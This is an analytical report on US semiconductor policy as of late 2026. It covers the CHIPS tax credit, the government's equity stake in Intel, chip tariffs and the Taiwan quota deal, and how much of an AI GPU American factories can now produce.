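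Industry groups want Congress to widen the credit as well as extend it. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit* (2026) says that the association and 17 other business groups asked for it to cover chip design. SEMI, which represents equipment and materials suppliers, also wants it to cover materials, gases and chemicals. OpenAI asked the White House to make it available for AI data centres, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025). Covering data centres would cost a great deal and do little to bring chip production home, because companies are already building them in the United States with imported chips.

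### From grant to shareholding: Intel

Intel is the only American company that both develops and makes leading-edge processors in the United States. It had won about $7.9 billion in CHIPS Act grants, and the government had paid $2.2 billion of that by August 2025. It was also due to receive $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make trusted chips for the Defense Department. On 22 August 2025 it agreed to give the government shares in return for the money it had not yet received.

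Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), its official notice to investors, describes a deal in which the government would pay Intel $8.9 billion, made up of $5.7 billion in remaining grants and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave program. In return, the government would get up to 433.3 million shares, a 9.9% stake, at an average of $20.47 each, below the market price. Intel issued about 275 million of these shares for the grant money. It put the other 159 million in escrow, to be released as it receives the Secure Enclave payments.

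The government has no seat on Intel's board and must usually vote as the board recommends. It could not sell any shares for the first year. It also received warrants to buy about 240 million more shares at $20 each, but can use them only if Intel's holding in its foundry business falls below 51% within five years. The warrants make it costly for Intel to sell the factories.

The deal weakened the government's other means of getting factories built. Intel received the $5.7 billion after the two sides removed the project milestones from its award, according to Particle.news' *Intel Amends CHIPS Deal, Issues Shares as U.S. Takes Near-10% Stake*. The government also gave up its right to reclaim the earlier $2.2 billion or to share in the profits from it. The deal ended Intel's duties under the old grant contract as far as the law allowed, except those for Secure Enclave. The limits on expansion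 in China probably survived, because they come from the CHIPS Act itself and the tax credit has a similar rule.

The government's deal for a stake in Intel added no public money for factories, because Intel had already been awarded all $8.9 billion. It did give Intel the cash sooner and with fewer conditions, which can help a company in the middle of an expensive expansion. Intel warned investors that it was losing its right to future grant payments, that existing shareholders would own a smaller share of the company, and that a court or Congress could find the deal unlawful. Intel also makes about three-quarters of its sales outside the United States, where other governments may treat a partly state-owned supplier differently.

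The stake has been a good but volatile investment so far. Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026) put its value at about $36 billion in April 2026. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) calculated that it reached $61 billion on 22 June and had fallen to $24 billion by early November. That is still more than two and a half times what the government paid. The Next Web's *US government's Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B* called the gain accidental and noted that the government had announced no plan for selling. A rising share price is also weak evidence that Intel is building more fabs than it would have built with the grants.

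Intel may have had little choice about giving the government a stake. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing the company's board and the Commerce Department over the deal. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* that court papers show the department pressing Intel to hand over shares for grants it had already won. A judge will hear the case on 10 December. Other companies have presumably noticed that the government can reopen an award after signing it, and may trust the next one less. A government that profits from a chipmaker's sales may also hesitate to restrict them.

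President Trump promised to make such deals "all day long", according to CRN's *Intel's US Equity Deal*. Later in 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to put $50 million of CHIPS money into Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker, and up to $150 million into xLight, a start-up developing light sources for EUV machines, in return for shares in both. The government has also awarded $2 billion of CHIPS money to nine quantum computing companies, according to FeedBagel's *U.S. Government Acquires 10% Stake in Intel with $8.9 Billion Investment*. None of these companies makes AI chips, and xLight is the only one whose product a leading-edge fab might use.

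### Would companies have built the factories anyway?

Supporters of the CHIPS Act usually point to how much investment followed it. Companies have announced more than 160 projects in 30 states, worth over $825 billion, 박지은 reports. In November 2024, when announced investment totaled about $450 billion, the U.S. Department of Commerce said it was due "in large part" to public investment.

The announced total can't show that subsidies caused the investment. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Charting Some Industrial Policy's Opportunity Costs* argues that new subsidies and new investment can arrive together without one causing the other. Demand for AI chips rose sharply in the same years, and chipmakers would have built more fabs somewhere even without subsidies. Companies can also announce more than they end up spending. The industry figures that Mickle cites put spending on American chip plants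 at $200 billion through 2030, though this figure and the announced total may not cover the same things.

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, more than two years before the CHIPS Act, and Wei dates the company's cooperation with the US government to early that year. TSMC may have expected help, but the Act itself cannot have caused that decision. The Act is much more likely to have prompted the third fab, because TSMC committed to it in the same announcement as the preliminary grant terms. TSMC's planned American investment has since grown to $265 billion. The $6.6 billion grant is 2.5% of that, far too little to explain the increase. The tax credit, tariffs and customers' demand for AI chips are all more plausible causes.

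How much the government pays for each *extra* dollar of investment depends heavily on what companies would have done without it. If a subsidy covers a share s of all investment, and a share p would have happened anyway, then

cost per extra dollar = s / (1 − p)

A 35% tax credit on $20 billion of investment costs the government $7 billion. If companies would have invested half of that anyway, the credit added $10 billion of investment, at a cost of 70 cents per extra dollar. If they would have invested four-fifths anyway, it added only $4 billion, at $1.75 per extra dollar, and the government could, at least on paper, have built the additional fabs itself for less.

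For plants already under construction when the rate went up, p must have been close to 1. For a second or third fab that a company could just as easily have built in Taiwan or Japan, it was probably much lower. The deadline may soon provide better evidence. If companies rush to start work in December 2026 and Congress lets the credit lapse, a sharp drop in new projects afterwards would show that the credit affects at least when they build. It would take several years of low investment to show that it also affects whether they build in the United States.

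Some critics would prefer to help all industries equally. Erica York, an economist at the Tax Foundation, argues that letting every company deduct the full cost of an investment immediately is simpler and more efficient than subsidising one industry. York calls the current winners "politically favored". The 2025 tax law already allows immediate deduction for most equipment and many factory buildings, but this is a much smaller benefit than the credit, which is worth 35% of a machine's price. At a tax rate of 21% and an interest rate of 8%, deducting the machine's cost immediately instead of in five equal yearly parts is worth about 3% of its price.

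Equal tax treatment also ignores the main security argument for supporting fabs, which is that they would help protect the US chip supply if Taiwan were blockaded. A general deduction helps a warehouse as much as a fab. But the security argument doesn't justify any particular rate, and both the 25% and 35% credits treat leading-edge fabs the same as plants making ordinary chips that the United States could easily buy elsewhere.

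In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, Adam Michel (2026) of the Cato Institute describes the credit as a subsidy for data centres and the AI build-out, and he would let it expire. Data centres can't claim it, so they benefit only if it makes chips cheaper or more plentiful. While chips are as scarce as they were in 2026, chipmakers can charge high prices, so they probably keep more of the benefit. That may be a stronger objection to the credit than Michel's. SK hynix, for example, has broken ground on an AI memory plant in Indiana, and with an operating margin of 80% it could surely afford the plant without the credit.

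Defenders of subsidies usually reply that other countries subsidise too. SEMI, whose members would receive the money, warned in July that letting the support lapse would threaten billions of dollars in planned American investment. Gelsinger makes a more substantial argument, based on flat-panel displays. China made almost none in 2004. By 2024, after heavy state funding, it had 72% of the world market for LCD panels, and Samsung and LG had given up on them. Gelsinger thinks China is trying to do the same with chips, and notes that the latest round of its national chip fund, at about $47.5 billion, is larger than the CHIPS Act's $39 billion.

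The comparison works better for older chips than for AI chips. Chinese panel makers could buy the machines they needed, but SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so money alone has not let it catch up with TSMC. In AI chips, the American problem is persuading TSMC, a friendly company with a huge lead, to build more of its fabs in Arizona. Gelsinger argues that this takes both tariffs, which give companies a reason to build in the United States, and the tax credit, which makes building there affordable.

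## How do tariffs and trade deals push production into the United States?

A tariff makes imported chips more expensive, and a government can then exempt companies that build fabs at home. The Trump administration adopted this approach for chips in January 2026, but so far it has worked mostly as a threat. The tariff now in force covers very few AI chips. The relief that Taiwanese chipmakers won applies to a wider tariff, which the United States had not proposed as of late November.

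### The January tariff

After finding that chip imports threaten national security, Commerce Secretary Lutnick recommended acting in two phases. The United States would first negotiate with chipmaking countries and put a 25% tariff on "a very narrow category" of chips. After the talks, it would impose broader tariffs at a "significant" rate, with relief for companies that invest in American production. Trump ordered the first phase in Proclamation 11002, and the tariff took effect on 15 January.

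The annex to the proclamation, printed in the Federal Register, uses two measurements to define the chips that pay. One is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The other is memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the processor and its memory. The tariff applies if a chip falls within either of these bands:

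- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, and bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB per second
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB per second

Nvidia's H200, for example, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The table shows the results of the same test for other GPUs, based on their makers' published specifications.

| GPU | TPP | Bandwidth (GB per second) | In a band? |
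| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes, the first |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes, the second |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Nvidia Rubin | over 100,000 | 19,200 | No |

Both bands have upper limits, so Nvidia's two newest generations escape the tariff because they are too fast.

Even chips inside the bands are exempt from the tariff if they are for one of seven uses in the United States: data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. Lutnick can also exempt other uses that he thinks strengthen the American supply chain.

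The data-centre exemption matters most, but it covers only large sites. The annex defines a US data centre as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, enough for roughly 70,000 H200s. A company with a few thousand GPUs at a smaller site has to qualify another way, perhaps as a start-up. The annex uses a securities-law definition of a start-up, which generally requires annual revenue below about $1.2 billion.

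In the first half of 2026, the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units, the customs category that includes servers, and the tariff raised almost no revenue from them. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, attributes this to the data-centre exemption. The exemption can explain only part of it, because Blackwell and Rubin systems would not owe the tariff even without the exemption.

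Customs normally refunds most of the duty on imported goods that are later exported. According to Shalev (2026), in *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips*, the proclamation rules out these refunds, so the tariff can also collect money on chips that only pass through the country, such as H200s bound for China. But a tariff with so many exemptions gives chipmakers very little reason to build an American fab.

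The stronger incentive comes from the same proclamation, in which Trump reserved the power to put "significant tariffs" on all semiconductors, chipmaking equipment and products made from them, depending on how negotiations went. He might pair these tariffs with a relief programme for domestic manufacturing. If a country had not reached an agreement within 180 days, by 13 July, he could take other action against its chips.

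### The deal with Taiwan

The United States and Taiwan signed an investment memorandum in January through their unofficial embassies. Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI projects, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*. Taiwan will also provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment, which means it will repay lenders if borrowers cannot. The guarantees could help smaller suppliers follow TSMC abroad, but they are not spending, so the two sums do not amount to $500 billion in promised investment.

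In return, the United States promised tariff quotas, which let a company import a set amount without paying future Section 232 duties on chips. While a Taiwanese company is building new capacity in the United States, it can import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity free of these duties. Above the quota, it pays a reduced rate. Once the project is finished, the quota falls to 1.5 times the new capacity.

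Suppose a company builds a fab in Arizona that can process 20,000 wafers a month.

| Stage | Made in the US per month | Duty-free imports per month | Total free of duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Construction | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| After completion | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |

The quota falls by exactly the amount that the new fab can make, so American customers can buy as much duty-free as before. However, 40% of it now has to come from Arizona. To supply all its American customers without paying duty, a company therefore needs American capacity equal to 40% of what they buy. Lutnick's goal of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip manufacturing to the United States is much more ambitious because Taiwan also supplies the rest of the world.

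A quota's value depends on what customs officers tax. If a wafer is worth $20,000 and the duty is 25%, both illustrative figures, each duty-free wafer saves $5,000. The quota in the example would save $3 billion a year during construction and $1.8 billion a year afterwards. Over four years of construction, it would save $12 billion, compared with a one-off tax credit of $7 billion on a $20 billion fab.

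A tariff on finished GPUs would make the quota far more valuable. The same wafer might yield 20 Rubin GPUs, worth $800,000 at an illustrative $40,000 each. The duty would then be $200,000 per wafer, forty times as much.

The department's fact sheet does not give a unit for capacity. If officials count wafers regardless of node, a company could build a cheap fab for older chips and use the quota to import leading-edge ones. The quota is for imports by the company that builds the fab, but Nvidia and its server makers usually import the AI chips, so officials would have to decide how those companies could use TSMC's quota. SK hynix's HBM raises a similar problem, because much of it enters the United States inside GPUs packaged in Taiwan.

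The timing of the quota could also encourage delay. A company gets its largest import quota before the fab makes any wafers, and the quota depends on planned capacity, so the company has some reason to announce a big fab and finish it slowly. The government can limit this because it has to approve the construction period, but it would need to be strict about extensions.

In February, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law by six votes to three, according to TechInsights' *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). These included the general "reciprocal" tariff, which the United States had agreed to cap at 15% for Taiwan. The chip terms are based on a different law, Section 232, and Taiwan's cabinet says the ruling does not affect them. The cabinet says in 台灣好新聞's news report *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果* (2026) that semiconductors and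 other information technology covered by those terms make up more than 70% of Taiwan's exports to the United States.

The administration is now rebuilding the general tariffs under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) reports that on 25 November the administration proposed duties of 15% to 35% on goods from 14 economies. Taiwan's proposed rate is 15%, but it could rise to 25% and apply to all Taiwanese products if the US trade representative is dissatisfied with Taiwan's commitments. Taiwan therefore has a reason to keep its investment promises even without a wider chip tariff, though its cabinet is confident that the 15% rate will hold.

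### What a tariff would cost data centres

A tariff on AI chips would raise costs for the American data centres that the administration wants companies to build. Their owners could not quickly switch to American-made GPUs, because a new fab takes years to build. If a GPU's die were made in Arizona but packaged in Taiwan, the importer might still owe duty on the value added in Taiwan.

The best-known estimate of that cost comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. In June, CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) estimated that a 25% tariff would add 15.6% to the cost of building a data centre. CCIA expected companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about 20% of the American data centres planned for 2026–2030. It put the loss at about $450 billion, or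 $90 billion a year, and said the tariff would threaten 243,000 jobs.

The estimated 15.6% increase in total cost requires about 62% of that cost to be imported equipment subject to the 25% duty (0.156 ÷ 0.25 = 0.62). Ending the data-centre exemption would not be enough, because Blackwell and Rubin are outside the duty's performance bands. The government would also have to widen the bands, and probably tax whole servers. Trump has reserved the power to do both.

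CCIA also counts the full $450 billion of lost construction as lost GDP, which is almost certainly too high because imports do not count towards GDP. If 62% of the cost is imported equipment, cancelling that construction would directly remove about $170 billion of American output over five years, or $34 billion a year. Some of that output would be delayed rather than lost. The estimate of lost GDP also leaves out the government's gain in revenue. On CCIA's figures, companies would pay about $280 billion in duty on the data centres they still built, which the government could spend or use to cut other taxes.

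The assumed 20% cut in construction is more plausible. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) cites a finding that purchases of information technology fall by 1.3% for each 1% rise in price, but uses a more cautious 1.15%. At those rates, a 15.6% cost increase would reduce construction by 18–20%. But both rates are for ordinary computers and software. AI companies that are renewing contracts for old GPUs at twice the original price seem less sensitive to cost, at least for now.

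Nvidia might absorb part of the tariff too, because the supply of GPUs is nearly fixed in the short run and most buyers are American. If those buyers refused to pay the full duty, Nvidia would have to find other buyers or accept a lower price. Its share of the tariff would depend on how many GPUs foreign data centres could take, which is limited by land, power and money.

Exemptions greatly reduce the cost of a chip tariff. The American Action Forum's *A Semi Semiconductor Tariff* estimates that a 25% tariff with many exemptions could raise costs by only $4 billion. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that a 100% tariff on all chips and products containing them would add $1.4 trillion to the cost of the build-out. CSIS does not expect a tariff that large, though Trump repeatedly threatened one as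 high as 100%.

A quarter of the CSIS figure is $350 billion. CCIA's numbers imply almost the same cost for a 25% tariff, since $450 billion is 20% of $2.25 trillion, and 15.6% of $2.25 trillion is $351 billion. The match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the main uncertainty is how companies would respond to the tariff.

The administration has responded to technology companies' warnings by saying that chipmakers can avoid the tariff. In a television interview on 2 September, Lutnick promised a "targeted, thoughtful" policy under which "if you build here, you don't pay", according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). He compared it with the government's treatment of drug companies, which received relief for making medicines in America.

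Lutnick's answer works for TSMC, which can build fabs, but it helps a cloud company only if the supplier has enough quota to cover the company's purchases. Tighter quotas would give chipmakers more reason to expand in the United States, but data centres would pay more in the meantime, raising the cost of AI.

### What happened to the wider tariff

The proclamation required Lutnick to update Trump on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July, so that Trump could decide whether to change the tariff. The Commerce Department had not published this update as of 27 August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Lutnick may have delivered it privately, since the proclamation does not require publication. Either way, companies planning data centres did not know how long their exemption would last.

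According to The Korea Times, Politico reported in late August that officials were considering a much wider tariff. One proposal would tax laptops, game consoles and data-centre servers as well as chips. Another would set separate rates and quotas for each country, with guidance for its main chipmakers. Lutnick confirmed in the September interview that tariffs were being prepared and that he wanted to tie relief to investment in American chip production. South Korea was discussing chip investments with Washington and pressing for exemptions, according to The News International's *US chip tariffs risk South Korea standoff* (2026).

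Taiwan's cabinet said on 26 November that the United States had not yet proposed a wider chip tariff. Since May, Washington has gradually introduced the tariff relief that the January memorandum promised for Taiwanese car parts, wood products and some metal parts for drones and aircraft. The chip quotas are still a promise of relief from a future tariff.

The administration has gone further with polysilicon, the purified silicon used in solar panels and chip wafers. On 6 August, Trump ordered a 15% tariff on polysilicon and related products from all countries, starting on 4 December. Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff* that chip-related companies with American investments can get exemptions. This resembles the policy Lutnick described for chips, though a tariff on polysilicon is far less of a problem for the AI industry than one on servers.

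The threat of a wider tariff may already have influenced investment. TSMC's extra $100 billion for the United States came six months after the memorandum, while the tariff was still undecided. But TSMC was also short of capacity, so demand alone could explain much of the increase. The threat more likely affected where TSMC chose to build than how much it invested.

A Section 232 tariff may not influence chipmakers for long, because a later president could reduce or end it by proclamation. A company that starts a fab now will need customers for it well into the 2030s. If the tariff were cut or ended, quotas for tariff relief would lose some or all of their value, while the company would still have the higher costs of its American fab. A chipmaker deciding whether to build therefore has good reason to value a tax credit written into law more than relief from a tariff that may never take effect.

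## How much of an AI GPU can the United States now make?

As of early December 2026, American factories can make the processor dies for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and build servers around finished GPUs. The steps in between still happen in Asia. American factories cannot yet make the dies for the newest GPU, Rubin, because TSMC will not have a 3 nm line running in Arizona until 2027.

| Part | US production, December 2026 | Next step |
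| --- | --- | --- |
| Processor dies | Blackwell (4 nm), but not Rubin (3 nm) | 3 nm production from the third quarter of 2027 |
| High-bandwidth memory | None in volume | SK hynix plant in Indiana, planned for 2028 |
| Advanced packaging | None for Nvidia's GPUs | Amkor plant planned for 2028, TSMC's before 2029 |
| Servers | Foxconn in Houston, Wistron in Dallas | Already under way |

### TSMC's Arizona fabs

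TSMC's first fab in Phoenix has made chips in volume on N4, a 4 nm process, since late 2024. It produced its first Blackwell wafer in October 2025. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the fab had made some of the first dies for the GB300, a later Blackwell product.

The fab seems to be running well. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the fab was contributing to TSMC's profits. According to 张, TSMC said in October that starting up its overseas fabs would reduce its 2026 profit margin by nearly 2 percentage points, the low end of its earlier forecast. This is only indirect evidence about Arizona, because TSMC attributed the low figure to its overall growth as well as cost cuts.

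The second fab will run the 3 nm process that Rubin needs. TSMC finished the building in 2025, was installing machines in October 2026 and expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027. That is earlier than its previous target of 2028 but later than the 2026 date it gave when it announced the fab. Customers also have to qualify their designs on the new line and have the dies packaged, so GPUs with 3 nm dies from Arizona may not reach data centres until around the start of 2028, when Rubin will be more than a year old.

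| Arizona fab | Process | Status | Volume production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | N4 | Operating | Since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 | Installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 | Under construction, machines due September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth | 2 nm or newer | Early site work | No date |
| Fifth | 2 nm or newer | Ground broken 4 December 2026 | No date |

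TSMC may beat its official date for the third fab. Saleem reports that TSMC plans to bring 2 nm and A16 production to the United States by 2028. The second fab should need about a year to go from installing machines to volume production, and at the same pace the third would be running in the second half of 2028. But 2 nm will be new to the site, so the third fab may well start later.

TSMC also expects to make A14 chips, the generation after 2 nm, in Phoenix eventually (Evertiq, *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus*, 2026). A14 production should begin at one of TSMC's sites in 2028, but the company has given no year for Phoenix (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026).

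### $265 billion or $365 billion?

TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona. It originally planned $65 billion, then added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

The higher figure comes from the groundbreaking ceremony on 4 December, where Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said the company was investing an additional $100 billion and President Trump said this took the total to $365 billion. Some news outlets reported a new commitment, including Fox Business in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026). TSMC then explained that Wei had meant the $100 billion from July and that its official investment "remains US$265 billion", according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased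 investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

A White House official stood by the $365 billion figure when Reuters asked about the difference, and a White House release the next day repeated it (EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026)). But TSMC, which would provide the money, says it has not promised any more.

Much of the $265 billion is years from being spent. It is meant to pay for 12 fabs and packaging plants and a research centre, and is more than four times what TSMC plans to invest worldwide in 2026. An analyst asked Wei in July when the latest part of this capacity would arrive, and Wei answered that "the schedule will depend on the market situation" (TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). In October TSMC expected to build 13 plants in Taiwan over the next several years and only five or six everywhere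 else combined. At that rate, much of the Arizona campus will be built in the 2030s.

### Intel and Samsung

Intel also makes leading-edge chips in Arizona. In late 2025 it began volume production there on 18A, its competitor to TSMC's 2 nm process, starting with its own laptop processors. In February 2025 Intel postponed the first of its planned Ohio fabs to 2030 or 2031.

In July 2025 Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla, which plans to have its AI6 processor made at Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas. At the time, Samsung planned to start operating the fab in 2026.

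Both companies add to US chipmaking capacity, and Tesla's processor is an AI chip. Neither gives Nvidia a quick alternative to TSMC, because Nvidia would first have to rework its GPU designs for another company's manufacturing process.

### Packaging

In July, Blackwell dies made in Arizona still went to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. TSMC executive Kevin Zhang said in April that the company aimed to offer CoWoS there before 2029 (Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026)).

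Amkor may get there first. It broke ground on a $7 billion packaging campus in nearby Peoria in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028. TSMC and Amkor agreed in 2024 to work together on bringing CoWoS to Arizona. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, but it uses its own methods, so Nvidia would have to adapt a GPU designed for CoWoS.

The lack of local packaging limits how much the Arizona fab adds to the world's GPU supply. In July, Wei told analysts that packaging capacity was still short, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). When packaging is the tightest limit, a die from Phoenix takes a place on a Taiwanese packaging line that a die from Tainan could have used, and the number of finished GPUs stays the same.

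For now, TSMC is adding packaging capacity fastest in Taiwan, where it is turning the southern town of Taibao into one of the world's largest packaging bases (Qin and Yang (2026), in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*). If China blockaded Taiwan before the American packaging plants opened, TSMC's Phoenix fab could keep making Blackwell dies, but they would pile up unpackaged.

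### Memory and servers

No company makes HBM in volume in the United States. Micron is American, but it makes its most advanced DRAM mainly in Taiwan and Japan. It is building a DRAM fab in Idaho and, as of December 2025, expected the first wafers in mid-2027. In January 2026 it began work on a site in New York that should start production around 2030. Micron has also promised to package HBM in the United States, but that plan is less advanced than the Idaho fab.

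SK hynix's $3.9 billion plant in Indiana is due to start production in the second half of 2028. It will stack and package DRAM dies into HBM but will not make the dies, which will presumably come from South Korea. By 2029, American plants could therefore make a GPU's processor dies, assemble its memory stacks and package it, but still depend on South Korea for the DRAM dies.

Server assembly is the easiest step to move to the United States because it requires neither EUV machines nor years of work to improve yield. Saleem reports that Foxconn has built a plant for GB300 servers in Houston and that Wistron has set up an assembly line in Dallas. Most servers probably still come from abroad, given how large server imports were in the first half of 2026.

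### How many GPUs could the first fab make?

TSMC does not publish the first fab's capacity and states on its website only that the Arizona site will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers per month. Its original 2020 plan was for 20,000 a month, so 24,000 is a reasonable assumption for a full fab.

A wafer holds about 60 dies of roughly 800 square millimetres, and a Blackwell GPU uses two. If every wafer in the fab went to Blackwell, monthly output would be

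GPUs = 24,000 × 60 × yield ÷ 2

| Yield | Good dies per wafer | GPUs per month | GPUs per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% (new line) | 12 | 144,000 | 1.7 million |
| 67% (mature line) | 40 | 480,000 | 5.8 million |
| 100% (physical limit) | 60 | 720,000 | 8.6 million |

The first two yields come from the earlier illustrative comparison of a new line with a mature one. At 67%, the fab would make 5.8 million Blackwell GPUs a year. A Blackwell GPU has about 2.3 times the processing performance of an H100, so that output would equal 13 million H100s, or about as much AI compute as the world added in 2025.

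Real output is far lower, partly because Nvidia has to share the fab. Apple is the fab's first and largest customer, and GeekRadar reports that the fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026. If these are typical phone chips of about 1 square centimetre, a wafer yields around 600 good ones, and Apple would need roughly 14,000 wafers a month, or nearly 60% of the assumed capacity. The share would be lower if many of them are smaller watch chips.

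The other 10,000 wafers could produce 200,000 Blackwell GPUs a month at the mature yield. But AMD also wants some of those wafers. It has tested and validated its fifth-generation EPYC server processors at the fab, according to AMD (2026), and it plans to make the sixth generation in Arizona on 2 nm. If Nvidia got a quarter of the fab's capacity, or 6,000 wafers a month, it could make at most 120,000 GPUs a month.

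Each of those 120,000 GPUs a month would then need a place on a packaging line in Taiwan and eight stacks of imported HBM, or 960,000 stacks a month in total. Some packages would also fail. If one in ten did, as in the earlier example, about 12,000 GPUs would be lost each month.

Nvidia and TSMC have not said how many Blackwell dies TSMC makes in Phoenix. The calculation suggests that a quarter of one fab could supply the dies for about 1.4 million AI GPUs a year, which is a lot for such valuable chips. The number of wafers is therefore probably not the hardest problem.

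### Workers and electricity

A shortage of skilled workers has delayed TSMC in Arizona before. In July 2023 the company postponed production at its first fab there from 2024 to 2025, saying it could not find enough people with experience installing chipmaking equipment, and brought in technicians from Taiwan.

TSMC expects the full campus to create 40,000 construction jobs and employ 18,000 people on site, compared with 6,000 for the first three fabs. Greater Phoenix has more than 140,000 jobs in occupations relevant to chipmaking, according to the local development council, so TSMC alone would need the equivalent of about one in eight. Intel and Amkor will be hiring from the same workforce. TSMC runs free training for technicians, who do not need a college degree, but experienced process engineers are harder to replace. A labour shortage does not seem to be delaying the second fab, since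 TSMC has brought its opening forward.

Electricity could become a problem later. If each of the 12 plants drew 150 megawatts on average (an illustrative figure, and probably too high for packaging plants), the campus would need 1.8 gigawatts, as much as a very large AI data-centre complex. Phoenix is also a major data-centre hub, so TSMC would be competing for grid connections. TSMC can afford to pay more for power than most customers, but new power stations and transmission lines would still take a long time to build.

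### Taiwan's rule on the newest node

Taiwan limits which processes TSMC can take abroad. Officials have described the policy as "N-2", meaning that overseas fabs must stay at least two generations behind the newest technology in Taiwan. An earlier version, "N-1", required a gap of one generation.

Whether TSMC's Arizona fab will comply with the N-2 rule depends on what counts as a generation. When the fab starts 3 nm production in 2027, TSMC will have been making 2 nm chips, which are one generation ahead, in Taiwan for well over a year. The fab would comply only if Taiwan's government counted A16, an improved version of 2 nm, as a second generation and TSMC was already producing it in Taiwan.

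So far, slow construction has probably done more than the rule to keep Arizona behind Taiwan. TSMC began volume production of 3 nm chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, almost five years before the planned start in Phoenix. The gap for 2 nm would be about three years if the third fab opened in late 2028. A14 may be the first serious test of the rule, because AMD hopes to be among the first companies to use A14 in Arizona and may not want to wait that long.

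The rule also matters less for GPUs than for phone chips. Nvidia's newest GPU in volume production uses 3 nm even though 2 nm is available, so a fab one generation behind can still make the best GPUs. A fab two generations behind would usually make the previous model.

### Could American factories meet half of demand?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has forecast that US output will meet half of domestic demand for chips. In September 2025 he described this as a fifty-fifty split between the United States and Taiwan.

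Across all kinds of chip, the United States looks fairly close to making half of what it uses, or very far from it, depending on what counts as American. Industry figures suggest that it will make about 10% of the world's chips in 2030, and it uses about a quarter of the world's chips. If those figures are comparable, American production would equal 40% of American demand. But if only chips *fully* made in the country count, as in Trump's January proclamation, the share is about 10%, and output would have to grow fivefold relative to demand to reach half.

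No GPUs like Blackwell and Rubin are made entirely in the United States. Making half of the ones Americans buy would be difficult, even counting only the dies. Suppose Americans buy 70% of the world's new AI compute, close to the share that five large American companies owned at the end of 2025. Half of that is 35% of world sales. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps tripling every year, companies will sell the equivalent of 120 million H100s in 2027. A Rubin GPU has at least six times an H100's processing performance, so that is up to 20 million Rubins, and the American target would be up to 7 million.

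At 20 GPUs per wafer, making 7 million Rubins a year would take about 29,000 wafers a month. That is more than the assumed capacity of the first Arizona fab, and Arizona will have a 3 nm process for only the last few months of 2027. Two or three more fabs could eventually supply that many dies if Apple and AMD left enough capacity available. The GPUs would also need 56 million stacks of HBM and 7 million advanced packages a year, but the United States does not produce HBM in volume and has no CoWoS line for the packaging.

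Domestic factories are therefore very unlikely to meet half of American demand for AI GPUs before about 2029, when the packaging plants in Arizona and the HBM plant in Indiana should be open. If demand is still growing quickly then, the target will be well above 7 million. Lutnick's forecast could come true for chips in general even if American AI companies still buy most of their GPUs from Asia.

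## How are China, Japan and the European Union securing their own supply?

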